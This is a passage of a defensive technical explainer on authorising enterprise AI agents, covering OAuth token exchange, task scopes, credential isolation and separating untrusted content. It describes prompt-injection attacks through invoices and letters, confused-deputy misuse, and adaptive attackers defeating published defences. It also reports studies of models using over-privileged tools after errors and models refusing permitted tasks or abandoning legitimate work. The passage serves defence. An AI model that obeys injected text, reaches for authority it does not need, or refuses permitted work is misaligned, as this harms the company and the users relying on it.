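Agents often present this credential through mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both ends show certificates. But a gateway usually ends the agent's connection and opens its own to the payment service, which then sees the gateway's certificate and cannot verify the agent's. In such cases, Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the agent also sign each request, so that proof of its identity passes through the gateway intact. Because a signed request can be copied and sent again, the receiving service needs to enforce short expiry times and check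 for repeats.

### One invoice through token exchange

Workload identity establishes which program is calling, but not what the program may do or for whom. Most companies control those permissions with OAuth 2.0, a family of standards that lets a program obtain limited access to a service without the user's password. An authorization server, which the company runs or rents, issues tokens, which are signed messages that list what the holder may do.

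An OAuth extension, RFC 8693, defines token exchange. A program sends the authorization server a token it already has and asks for a different one, usually for another service or with narrower permissions. OpenAI proposes starting from a task token, which links a piece of work to the running agent and the person who requested it. For invoice 2214, the sequence could run as follows:

1. The clerk signs in through the company's single sign-on page and approves the agent's access. The authorization server sends the agent a one-time code.
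2. The agent returns the code and proves its own identity with its workload credential. The server issues a task token for invoice 2214.
3. When the agent is ready to pay, the harness sends the task token back and asks for permission to submit this payment. The server checks that the task allows it and issues a payment token.
4. The harness attaches the payment token to the call. The payment service checks every field before it moves any money.

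The two tokens have the same fields but different contents. The lifetimes here are illustrative.

| Field | Task token | Payment token | What the payment service checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sub`, the person or system represented | The clerk | The clerk | The clerk may request this payment |
| `client_id`, the agent | Invoice agent | Invoice agent | The agent may submit payments |
| `aud`, the intended recipient | Authorization server | Payment service | The token is for this service |
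| `scope`, the permitted action | Process invoice 2214 | Pay invoice 2214 | The call matches the invoice |
| `exp`, the expiry time | 10 minutes | 1 minute | The token is still valid |

The service also verifies the signature, since otherwise anyone could forge a token. The purchase-order system would reject the payment token, and the payment service would reject the task token, because the `aud` field would not match. An intruder who stole the payment token could use it for only one minute, and only to pay one invoice that the company was already about to pay. With a static key, the intruder could submit payments until somebody noticed and replaced the key.

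Even a one-minute token works for anyone who holds it, unless the company adds another control. NIST recommends Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), in which the sender signs each request with a private key that matches the token. A thief who copied only the token could not produce the signature.

An invoice with no discrepancies takes five calls, so giving each call its own token would mean 2,000 exchanges a day for 400 invoices. No one could approve that many by hand, so the authorization server has to apply rules, and those rules must be precise. Ordinary OAuth scopes are often as broad as "payments", which would let the agent pay any supplier. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that can carry finer details. Granting access task by task also involves translating requests in ordinary language into those details, which the draft by Kasselman and colleagues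 does not cover.

The payment service may consist of several small programs that pass a request along, and a token that all of them can use may end up in a log file. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds such a token there and uses it to make a larger payment. They recommend exchanging the token for a transaction token that is valid only for the original payment, including the amount. They also warn against tools that forward the agent's token to another service. The tool should exchange it for a token of its own, so that each service receives only what it needs.

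Some older systems accept only a password. For these, a credential manager can hold the password and use it for the agent, provided it records the task and the clerk for each use. The old system's log will still show only the shared login.

None of these checks would detect a false bank account number in a genuine task. If a fraudster uses a letter to trick the agent into entering one, the payment token will still correctly name the clerk, the agent and the invoice, and the service will pay. Token exchange can limit the fraud to that invoice, but a separate control has to verify the account.

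### Whose permissions should apply

A token can name both the clerk and the agent, but the company still has to decide whose permissions count. Microsoft finds that teams consistently fail to settle whether an agent acts under its own identity, the user's or a mixture, and that the question then comes up during an incident. The company can choose from three rules.

In the following comparison, the clerk can submit payments but cannot edit vendor records. The agent can use its eight tools, but the company has closed the agent's route to the HR database.

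| Action | Clerk's permissions | Agent's permissions | Only what both may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Change a supplier's bank account | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Open the clerk's own personnel record | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Process invoices overnight with nobody signed in | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Renew the document-signing subscription | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

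With the clerk's permissions, the agent can do anything the clerk can do, including tasks unrelated to invoices. The danger grows with the user's seniority. If the finance director had started the task, an instruction hidden in an invoice could cause the agent to do more harm.

If the agent uses its own permissions, it can become a confused deputy. The clerk cannot change a supplier's bank account, but can ask the agent to do it. The insider in the agencies' software-update example got an agent to delete firewall logs in the same way. Scheduled jobs still have to run with the agent's own permissions because no user is present. The company can limit the risk by giving overnight runs a separate identity with fewer permissions.

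The overlap avoids both problems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* explains that both limits are needed because a user may ask for something the company forbids the agent to do, and the company may give an agent tools that a particular user is not entitled to use. But the overlap will sometimes block legitimate work. When a supplier really has changed banks, the clerk's request fails, and someone with the right to edit vendor records has to take over. That delay is useful when the change is to a bank account, but it would be a nuisance for a postcode correction.

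The overlap can also allow more than the task requires. Both the clerk and the agent may pay existing suppliers, so all three rules allow the subscription renewal. The company needs to limit permissions by task as well. If *U*, *A* and *T* are the sets of actions permitted to the clerk, to the agent and for the task, the agent may take only the actions in *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*. For invoice 2214, *T* contains one payment to one supplier, so the agent can't pay for the renewal.

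Each downstream service should check the identity, role and scope again on every call. Microsoft advises this because a service that assumes an earlier component has checked them becomes the weakest point in the system.

### Passing authority to sub-agents

Suppose the invoice agent starts a sub-agent to find the delivery note for invoice 2214. The sub-agent needs to search the document store, but not to send email or pay anyone. If the harness copied the task token to it, the sub-agent could also exchange that token for a payment token.

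The sub-agent's token should therefore carry no more permissions than the invoice agent's and expire no later. If the task token has six minutes left, the sub-agent's token can last at most six minutes. *Authorization Architectures* describes a well-formed delegation graph as one in which authority only narrows from one step to the next. The Australian Signals Directorate goes further, recommending that agents be unable to change their own privileges, or to delegate without approval unless the grant has an expiry timer and a recorded chain.

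For invoice 2214, the delegation chain runs from the clerk to the invoice agent to the sub-agent. RFC 8693 defines an `act` field for the current actor, and earlier actors can be nested inside it. Under the standard, a service bases its decision on the current actor and the token's main fields, and earlier actors are informational only. The document store therefore would not refuse a request merely because an untrusted agent appeared earlier in the chain. The authorization server has to check at each exchange that the new token grants no more permissions than the old one, because it can still compare the two at that point.

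Chains can also merge. The legal department's agent might use the same document-searching sub-agent, which would then hold tokens from two departments. Each token's permissions are narrowed correctly, but a sub-agent that pooled the tokens could fetch a confidential legal file while working on an invoice. The harness should keep the tokens separate and supply only the one for the current task.

Kasselman and colleagues would require the log to identify the agent, the person or system it acts for, the resource, the requested action, the decision and the time. A correlation number links the entries that belong to one request. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) observe in an IETF draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, that audit systems often record isolated events but don't consistently show who delegated what to whom. If the sub-agent's search and the agent's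 payment are in separate logs with no common number, an investigator has to match them by time, which is unreliable when the agent is processing several invoices at once.

### Keeping credentials out of the model's context

The harness makes the calls and can add the token itself, so the model never needs access to it. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires that the model have no access to the agent's credentials or to any that its tools need.

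Anything in the context, the text the model reads on each turn, can reappear in the model's output. An invoice could contain a hidden instruction to include the model's access key in an email to the supplier. If the key is not in the context, the model cannot disclose it. Keeping the key out also prevents the harness from copying it into conversation logs or the agent's memory, where it could be available to later tasks.

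A secret can still reach the context in other ways. NIST notes that companies often leave keys unprotected in configuration files, documents and logs, all of which an agent may read. An agent may also ask the user for a secret. MCP's elicitation feature lets an agent request more information during a task, and a manipulated agent could use it to request a password. The MCP specification warns developers against using the feature for sensitive information.

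If the agent can run shell commands, the harness should not keep tokens in files or settings on the same machine, because a command could print them into the context. A separate credential broker avoids this by storing secrets and attaching them to approved calls. But the broker protects only the secrets, so a manipulated model can still generate a payment request, and the harness will attach a valid token if the task allows payments.

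### Which standards are finished

As of December 2026, a company can build most of this with published standards and existing products, but the standards specific to agents are still drafts.

| Standard or guide | Use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and token exchange | Limited access through tokens | Published |
| SPIFFE | Workload identity | Published and widely deployed |
| Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) | A common IETF model for workload identity | Drafts |
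| Transaction tokens | Limiting a token to one transaction | Draft |
| *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* | Applying these standards to agents | Draft, now with an IETF working group |
| NISTIR 8587 | Protecting tokens from theft and forgery | Draft |
| NIST practice guide on agent identity | A worked example with commercial products | Planned |

The IETF's WIMSE working group has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version, according to a record last updated on 9 September. OpenAI's guide, published in August, still listed the draft as the work of individuals. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the document, and its contents may change. Kasselman and colleagues work for companies including Amazon Web Services, Okta, Ping Identity and OpenAI, several of which sell identity services. They know the existing systems well but also have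 an interest in a solution that builds on those systems.

Progress on the underlying workload standards has been slow. According to API Evangelist, a commentator's site, the WIMSE architecture has gone through eight revisions since April 2024, with no finished standard. The draft on workload credentials was in its last call for comments within the working group in July 2026, according to IETF meeting minutes, with hopes of finishing before the next meeting, in San Francisco.

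NIST is at an earlier stage. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems with commercial technology, published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues in February to ask whether and how it should run a project on agent identity. Galluzzo (2026), in the conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, listed for 10 November, reported over 600 formal responses and still described the demonstration project as planned. NCCoE invites further comments on the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), which also has a summary of those received. The proposed work covers agents inside an enterprise but not those from untrusted outside sources, so it would not help the invoice agent's company verify an agent sent by a supplier.

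None of these documents measures how much separate identities or short-lived tokens reduce losses from agents. The case for them rests on long experience with stolen passwords and keys, which NIST calls the root cause of many substantial security incidents. A company can reasonably adopt OAuth and SPIFFE now and keep any features that depend on draft specifications inside its authorization server, where it can change them without rebuilding every agent.

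## Granting tool access task by task

A token can carry a narrow permission, but someone still has to decide what the permission covers. Companies usually set employees' permissions by role. An accounts clerk receives every permission that accounts clerks need over a year, because administrators do not have time to reissue permissions for each task. An invoice agent given such a role can use all eight tools even while it looks up a delivery date.

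*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of a "support assistant" role, whose permissions ought to vary with the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data, but a role cannot express any of that. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that companies no longer have to accept this limitation, because an agent's task arrives as text, which software can read and use to issue permissions in a fraction of a second. Each piece of work can then have a task scope that sets the tools, data, limits and duration for that work alone.

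### Five levels at which access can narrow

*Authorization Architectures* applies least privilege at five levels: the tools shown to the model, the calls it may make at the current step, the arguments of each call, the data returned, and the authority an agent passes to a sub-agent.

Hiding a tool is the simplest way to limit an agent. The harness leaves the tool out of the list it sends the model and refuses any call to it, in case the model guesses the name. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes an agent that summarises an email. The agent does not need to send, forward or delete anything, and if it lacks the tools for those actions, an instruction hidden in the email cannot make it take them. The paper's system shows the model a risky tool only when the task needs it and a trusted step, such as a user's confirmation, has authorised it.

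The system also favours safer routes to the same result by choosing the one with the fewest points. Each call adds one point plus a risk penalty multiplied by a weight that the company chooses. The penalty is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk tool and 4 for a high-risk tool. At the default weight of 2, one high-risk call adds 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 points, so the system would use up to eight low-risk calls instead. In a controlled benchmark, no high-risk tool appeared without authorisation, and agents still completed the tasks that needed one. Seven hosted models showed the same pattern.

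Hiding other tools does not stop an agent from misusing the ones it can see. Iyer and Babu say their method does not catch bad arguments to an authorised tool. An agent could use an authorised payment tool to pay the wrong account, so the scope also has to limit recipients, amounts and search terms. It can limit the number of calls too, for example to one payment per invoice.

Limiting the data that tools return reduces what an agent could leak. An agent that is only matching an invoice needs the supplier's payment terms and just the last four digits of its bank account number. A sub-agent looking for the delivery note should be able to search only that supplier's documents, with no other access.

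### Separate scopes for matching and payment

Suppose the harness has already collected invoice 2214 and converted it to text under an earlier scope. The agent now has to match the invoice to its purchase order and, if they agree, pay it. Matching and payment are separate tasks with separate scopes. The durations are illustrative.

| Limit | Matching invoice 2214 | Paying invoice 2214 |
|---|---|---|
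| Tools | Read purchase orders, read vendor records, query the document store | Submit payment |
| Number of calls | Up to 20 | One |
| Arguments | This vendor only | This vendor, the amount on the purchase order, the bank account on file |
| Data returned | Order lines, delivery dates, payment terms, last four digits of the bank account | Whether the payment succeeded |
| Authority passed on | A sub-agent may search the document store for this vendor | None |
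| Duration | 10 minutes | 1 minute |

All three matching tools are read-only, so the agent cannot move money, send an email or change a record at this stage, whatever it reads. A hidden instruction to replace the supplier's bank account would fail because neither scope includes the tool for editing vendor records.

A fixed program should set the limits on the payment by copying the amount and account from the purchase order and the vendor record. The agent must not set them, because an instruction in the invoice it reads could change them. The program should also compare the figures before it opens the payment scope, because a manipulated agent could report a false match. If they differ, the scope stays closed and the invoice goes to the clerk.

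### Four ways of setting the scope

| Method | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed template for each kind of task | Frequent, uniform work | Unusual cases need a person |
| Administrators' rules | Limits that hold across many tasks | Rules need accurate facts about each request |
| Software that reads the task | Varied requests in ordinary language | The software misreads some tasks |
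| Expansion on request | Work whose needs emerge along the way | People approve requests too readily |

The two scopes for invoice 2214 are templates with blanks for the vendor, order number and amount. Templates suit the invoice agent because most of its 400 daily invoices differ only in those details. Writing a template still takes judgment, because a task may have no single smallest set of permissions, as *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out. For example, the agent could confirm a delivery by searching either the document store for the delivery note or the mailbox for the supplier's dispatch notice, and neither permission includes the other. A standard risk rating may not settle the choice. Microsoft's scale gives the same rating to a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where software can request an operation) and one that reaches 11. The paper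 recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

Administrators can also write general rules, such as one that lets an agent read a vendor record only if that vendor has an open invoice. *Authorization Architectures* describes Progent, a research system that checks every tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments. The survey warns that such rules depend on trustworthy facts. If the model reports the purpose of a request or the sensitivity of a document, it influences what it is allowed to do.

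Software that reads the task can handle requests nobody has written a template for. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) presents PAuth, which works out which operations the user's words imply. The researchers tested it on banking, travel and office tasks by changing the amount or recipient of a transfer, calling tools the task did not require, and trying to skip a condition that guarded a sensitive call. PAuth has to reject all of these. It also has to block vague tasks, such as "Pay the invoice" with no amount or account, until somebody makes them precise.

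Some access needs become clear only during the work. A coding assistant that has summarised a repository's issues with read-only tools may next have to fix a failing build, which requires write access to the code. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with a small baseline of access and can request more within limits set by its owner. The extra access expires automatically. A ceiling forbids certain combinations of access outright, so the invoice agent, for example, could be barred from both changing a vendor's bank details and paying that vendor in the same session.

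Each lease also uses up part of a budget, and the amount rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination of properties. If the agent already has a fraction φ of the combination's properties, the amount is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ). With three such properties, the multiplier is 1.5 when the agent has one and 3 when it has two, and the agent cannot get the third no matter how much budget remains. Properties stay on the session's record after a lease ends, because the agent still has the information it read.

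Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested this design. Its main attraction is that software can grant requests inside the envelope without asking a person. Asking each time may achieve little, since one vendor reports that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts.

### How much a task classifier removes

Noyan's September 2026 evaluation measures how much access a task classifier removes and how often it removes too much. It uses 600 task prompts that a language model generated for a fictional company with six departments. Each prompt is labeled with the minimum permissions it needs, out of 15, such as reading a database or sending external email. Noyan trained the classifier, a language model with 355 million parameters, on 500 prompts and tested it on the other 100. The model is small enough for a company to run on its own machines.

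An agent receives a permission only if its department's role includes that permission, the classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no rule forbids combining it with the others. Noyan measures an agent's exposure by adding up the weights of its permissions, which are 3 for high risk, 2 for medium and 1 for low. An agent that holds all 15 permissions (four high-risk, eight medium-risk and three low-risk) has an exposure of 4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31.

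| Limits in force | Severity-weighted exposure removed | Test tasks that lost a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Role limits | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role limits and task classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| Role limits, task classifier and rules | 84.4% | 23% |

These percentages are measured against an agent that holds every permission in the company, which is a weak baseline. An agent that already has role limits is a more realistic one, and adding the classifier removed 78.3 per cent of the exposure those limits left, so the advantage over roles is still large. However, the measure also counts the removal of permissions the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 per cent. The extra 0.2 points from combining role limits with the classifier came entirely from two tasks that lost a necessary permission.

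Before the experiments, Noyan decided that a system would be practical only if fewer than 10 per cent of tasks lost a permission they needed and precision, roughly the share of granted permissions that were necessary, reached 0.90. No tested setting met both conditions. With only 100 test tasks, the true share of tasks that lose a needed permission under the combined system could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 32 per cent, but even 16 per cent is above the limit.

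A larger model changed the balance of errors but did not eliminate them. Claude Haiku 4.5, with six examples in its prompt, withheld a necessary permission in 11 per cent of tasks. It gave at least one unnecessary permission in 42 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the small classifier.

Noyan found that changing the permissions was more promising than enlarging the classifier. A quarter of the unnecessary grants involved a single permission, reading a database, which covers both harmless and sensitive records. A classifier can only grant or deny the whole permission, so the company would have to split it into separate ones. Using a fixed allowlist instead of the classifier for decisions about external email cut the share of tasks that lost a needed permission from 21 to 18 per cent.

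If the combined system's 23 per cent applied to the invoice agent, 92 of its 400 daily invoices would stall. Invoices vary much less than the work of six departments, so templates should do better for them. The classifier is more useful for a general assistant with unpredictable requests. Noyan trained and tested it on the same six departments, so it might do worse in a new department.

### When someone has altered the task description

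Noyan tested only legitimate prompts and acknowledges that the classifier will grant too much access if an attacker has altered the task description. Suppose the fictional company builds its task descriptions from email subject lines, and a fraudster sends an email with the subject "Invoice 2214 and change of bank details". The classifier would correctly conclude that the task requires editing vendor records. Iyer and Babu found a similar weakness in their system, whose protection failed when hidden instructions could forge the confirmation that unlocks a tool.

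The company should therefore set the scope from the clerk's request and a fixed template before the agent reads the invoice. The vendor's name and invoice number must come from the invoice, but a program can check them against open purchase orders. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend cryptographic integrity checks on task definitions and constraints. For example, the authorization server could sign the task description when the clerk approves it, and the gateway would reject any description that had changed since. The signature would not reveal whether the description was already false when the clerk approved it.

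Role limits added almost nothing in Noyan's test, but they are valuable here because they do not depend on the description. The clerk cannot edit vendor records, so an agent limited to the clerk's permissions cannot either, whatever the subject line contains.

### Models often choose stronger tools than they need

A scope may still leave the agent with several tools that could do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested which ones models choose. Each of the 544 simulated scenarios offered three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, any of which could complete the task alone. The simulation made some calls to the lower-privilege tools fail with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted how often, within five turns, a model used a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones.

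Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B reached 64.9 per cent, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 started with a higher-privilege tool in only five scenarios, but switched to a higher-privilege tool in 13 scenarios after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. A temporary fault in the purchase-order system could similarly lead the invoice agent to use an administrator's tool if it had one.

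General safety training did not reliably reduce the use of unnecessarily strong tools. One method cut a small model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but the model's use of such tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Refusing harmful requests and choosing the narrowest tool for a legitimate request seem to be different skills. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, and reduced Qwen3-8B's use of unnecessarily strong tools to 27 per cent.

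Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the 544 scenarios in October with eight models. They tried adding a label to each tool's description, with its type of privilege (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They also tried an instruction to prefer the least privilege and to retry at the same level after an error. As a control, they labelled the tools with response times. Qwen3.5-397B, one of the five larger models in the test, gave these results:

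| What the model received | Used a stronger tool before trying all the others | Used a stronger tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |
| Response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |

Labels alone halved the first measure but hardly changed the second, so they mostly delayed the use of stronger tools. In one scenario, the model had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a stronger tool. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools before switching. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked. Every ordinary tool in the test worked on the second call, so the model never needed a stronger one.

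Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, rarely used a stronger tool, but it finished only 19.9 per cent of scenarios without extra help. This was because it usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported failure, which is safe but leaves the task undone.

Both experiments used simulated tools and more errors than a working system should produce, so their percentages are poor forecasts for a real deployment. But the experiments show that a model may use authority it doesn't need even when nobody is attacking it. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels complement enforcement but cannot replace it. Even with labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B used a stronger tool in almost two out of five scenarios, which would have been impossible if the scope had excluded those tools.

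### Why the model should not judge its own permissions

A company could instead explain its access rules to the model and ask it to refuse anything they forbid. *SudoBench* (2026) tested ten models on pairs of requests, one that the model should carry out and one that it should refuse. Without information about who had authorised what, models carried out both requests in 55.2 per cent of pairs and neither in 34.4 per cent. When the researchers labelled each instruction with its source, models passed 91.2 per cent of the tests that called for a refusal, but only 58.0 per cent of those that called for action. Adding further authorisation details lowered the second figure to 53.8 per cent. Some models refused simply because a request involved personnel data, even though they had permission to use it.

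*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) found similar errors, with some models searching widely and running into access controls on their first step and others abandoning legitimate work. Listing the required checks fixed most of the failures, but the controlled experiments were small and only one of four improvements remained significant after statistical correction.

A company that relies on the model would therefore suffer both unauthorised actions and unnecessary refusals. *Authorization Architectures* treats the model's judgment as a first filter that reduces bad requests, and leaves the final decision to software outside the model. The survey notes that a check close to the model has more information about the task, but the agent may find a way around it, while a check at the service is hard to avoid but may have no information about the task.

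The invoice agent's calls should be checked at both the gateway and the payment service. The gateway can identify the open invoice and compare each call with the scope. The payment service may receive only a token, but every payment must go through that service. If the token is obtained through token exchange and tied to one payment, the service can refuse a different amount or supplier.

### Checking permission at every call

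In the support-ticket scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker takes over a scheduling component and reaches customers' accounts, partly because the system checks permission only once. The organisation grants broad access at startup, and the agent keeps using the stored permissions after the takeover. The attacker can then use the agent to reach account-management functions that should have required a new check for each request.

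The agencies recommend that a central policy service verify identity and authorisation for every request. The invoice agent's 2,000 calls a day would require one check every 43 seconds on average, a trivial load for software. Each check should use current facts, because another process may have paid the invoice since the task began, or the company may have suspended the supplier. The gateway should also close the scope for matching as soon as the match is complete, because a token can remain valid after its task ends.

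Noyan's rules against dangerous combinations of permissions show another benefit of checking during the task. One rule withheld web access from any agent that could also read a database, unless its department had an exemption. With the classifier switched off, the rules reduced the role limits of three departments by 11.5 to 13.6 per cent, but blocked 6 to 31 per cent of their legitimate tasks. This happened because the system checked everything the role allowed before the task started. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both permissions. Checking only when an agent tried to use the second permission would have let those 56 proceed, although Noyan has not yet tested that version.

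### When a connector gains new functions

An MCP client fetches the list of tools from the provider's server, so a connector can gain functions without anyone at the company installing an update. If a scope allows everything the document-store connector offers, the agent can use a new "delete file" tool at once. If the scope lists permitted tools by name, the agent can't use the new one until somebody adds it to the list.

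The agencies recommend that the company keep a list of approved tools and versions and check it regularly. The gateway can store a copy of each approved tool's name, description and arguments, and block the tool if any of them changes. A new argument could, for example, let a search tool share its results with outsiders. The model uses descriptions to choose tools, and persuasive wording can make it choose one more often, so the agencies advise a standard format that avoids such wording.

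A reviewer should then ask which tasks need the new function. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) examined skills, the add-on packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. One skill's stated purpose was to record and chart periods of focused work, but it also included instructions to collect the computer's network settings and command history and send them to an outside recipient. A less clear case was a code analysis skill that also collected details of the computer and uploaded its report. This was proper when the user asked for it, but excessive when the user wanted only a local summary.

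Wu and colleagues examined 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed that 6,590, nearly one in ten, took actions beyond what some task required. They suggest that marketplaces run the same check on every new or updated skill, and that users run it before installation. A company could do both for its own connectors. But a change inside the provider's server would not show up in the list of tools or the description. The credential behind a read-only connector should therefore be read-only too, so that an unexpected attempt to write fails at the service.

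### The cost of granting too little

The identity vendor Okta argues that restricting an agent to one system makes it "safe but useless", because agents are valuable for working across systems. Okta bases this on 10,000 simulated attack runs, in which access to more services made agents both more capable and easier to exploit. It adds that users will not wait for better security, citing OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can reach its owner's messages, email and browser and has received over 150,000 stars on GitHub.

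If lost permissions stalled 92 invoices each day and each took a clerk five minutes to sort out, the company would lose nearly eight hours of work a day. Staff might respond by asking an administrator to widen the template permanently, or by pasting invoices into a personal assistant that the company does not control, where none of its scopes would apply. OpenClaw's popularity shows that people want agents with broad access, but it does not show how often narrow limits drive employees to unapproved tools.

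But Okta's objection applies to limits that confine an agent to one system all the time. A task scope can let the agent use several systems together when the job requires it, then withdraw access afterwards. The invoice agent could use all eight tools over a day without ever having access to more than three at once. Okta recommends task-based access as the solution, and sells products for it. Wu and colleagues offer some evidence that agents can still do useful work under narrow limits. They changed over-privileged skills so that the excessive actions ran only when a task called for them. This cut these actions by 88.56 per cent, and the agents still completed every legitimate task in the evaluation.

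An excessive permission can go unnoticed until someone misuses it, but a missing one usually makes a task fail the same day. This favours starting with narrow permissions, provided the company fixes mistakes quickly. The company could first run the matching scope in observe-only mode, which records what the scope would have blocked without blocking it. After a few weeks, administrators would know which permissions the template lacks. The payment scope is too dangerous to leave open this way, so it should block from the first day.

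*Authorization Architectures* recommends measuring false denials, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks a system prevents. The company could count refusals by template to see whether one supplier's unusual paperwork or a badly written rule is causing most of them.

### Agents that operate a screen

Some agents work through a web browser or desktop by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Their tools are much harder to scope because the effect of a click or keystroke depends on what is on the screen. Suppose the fictional company's bank had no connector and the invoice agent had to use the bank's website. One click could open a statement, and another in the same place on the next page could send a payment. Hiding the click tool would stop the agent from working, and limiting the tool's arguments would only restrict where on the screen it could click.

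Christodorescu and colleagues consider it pointless to write access rules for clicks and keystrokes. They describe ceLLMate, a research system that instead checks the requests a browser sends to a website. Whatever the agent clicks to make a payment, the browser has to send a request containing details such as the recipient and amount. A checkpoint could compare those details with the payment scope before letting the request through.

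To do this, the checkpoint needs information about which requests make payments and which fields hold the amount and recipient. CeLLMate relies on the website's developers to supply it. Automatically turning a task described in ordinary language into rules for these requests is still a research problem. The method also covers only what passes through the browser, so it may not cover an agent that operates a desktop accounting program.

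If the clerk has signed in to the bank in the browser, the agent can use every function the clerk can, including ones unrelated to invoices. A separate bank login with permission only to prepare payments would limit the damage, even if the company could not interpret any of the agent's clicks. Where a service offers a connector with named tools, the company should use it for payments and keep screen control for systems the agent cannot reach any other way.

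## Keeping untrusted content away from sensitive actions

Suppose a letter that appears to come from a supplier gives new bank details, and a clerk authorized to edit vendor records asks the invoice agent to make the update. The task scope lets the agent read the letter and edit only that vendor's bank details. If a fraudster wrote the letter, the agent enters the fraudster's account number without exceeding any of its limits.

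*Authorization Architectures* treats prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which outside text leads an agent to act with the user's authority. Tokens and task scopes limit only the authority delegated to the agent, so the survey proposes that the checkpoint also consider where the content that prompted an action came from.

### Why instructions to the model are a weak defence

Telling the model to treat everything in the mailbox as information and never as orders is unreliable. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, explains that the user's request and the text of the letter reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the small units of text that it processes. The model therefore cannot reliably weigh an instruction by its source. A passage that Willison (2025) quoted in October describes how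 attackers can get around the obvious fixes. They can write their own delimiters if a developer uses delimiters to mark off untrusted text, or claim a high priority for their instructions if the developer ranks instructions by priority.

Filters that look for hidden instructions have done badly against determined attackers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks (described in Willison, 2025, *New prompt injection papers*). Most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attackers who could revise their wording after each failure got past most of the defences over 90 per cent of the time, and participants in a 500-person competition defeated all 12.

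Newer models resist prompt injection better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. The attacks succeeded in 36.1 per cent of tasks with GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. But these attacks were fixed in advance, and the paper cites a large public competition in which adaptive attackers succeeded against every frontier model tested. Fable 5 also refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, possibly because the benchmark resembled an attack. A resistant model helps, but an architect cannot rely on it to limit what the agent will do.

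### Two rules on dangerous combinations

If a manipulated model may do anything its tools allow, the company can at least avoid giving it a harmful set of tools. Willison's rule is to avoid combining three things, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data

If an agent can access private data, read untrusted content, and communicate externally, an attacker can trick it into collecting and leaking that data. The agent can leak data through several routes, including emails and requests to load images, which can carry data to the server hosting the image.

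Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **[A]** It can process input from sources that may not be trustworthy.
- **[B]** It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- **[C]** It can change the state of a system or send information outside.

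Starting a new session clears the earlier text from the model's context window. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not work autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

The two rules give different results for the invoice agent. The table assumes that a fixed program sets the details of each payment, so the agent cannot hide a message in the payment reference.

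| Work | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Any invoice, with all eight tools available | Present | Needs supervision |
| Matching an invoice with read-only tools | Absent | Allowed |
| Paying in the session that read the invoice | Absent | Needs supervision |
| Paying in a fresh session, from company records only | Absent | Allowed |
| Changing a bank account on the strength of a letter | Absent | Needs supervision |

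Based on the payment rows, one easy improvement would be for the harness to close the matching session and start a new one for payment. The new session would receive the checked figures but none of the supplier's text.

The main gap in the trifecta is that it covers only data theft, as Willison acknowledges. Changing the bank account in a vendor record sends nothing out of the company, but the next payment goes to the fraudster. Willison credits Meta with adding changes of state, such as this edit, to the risks covered.

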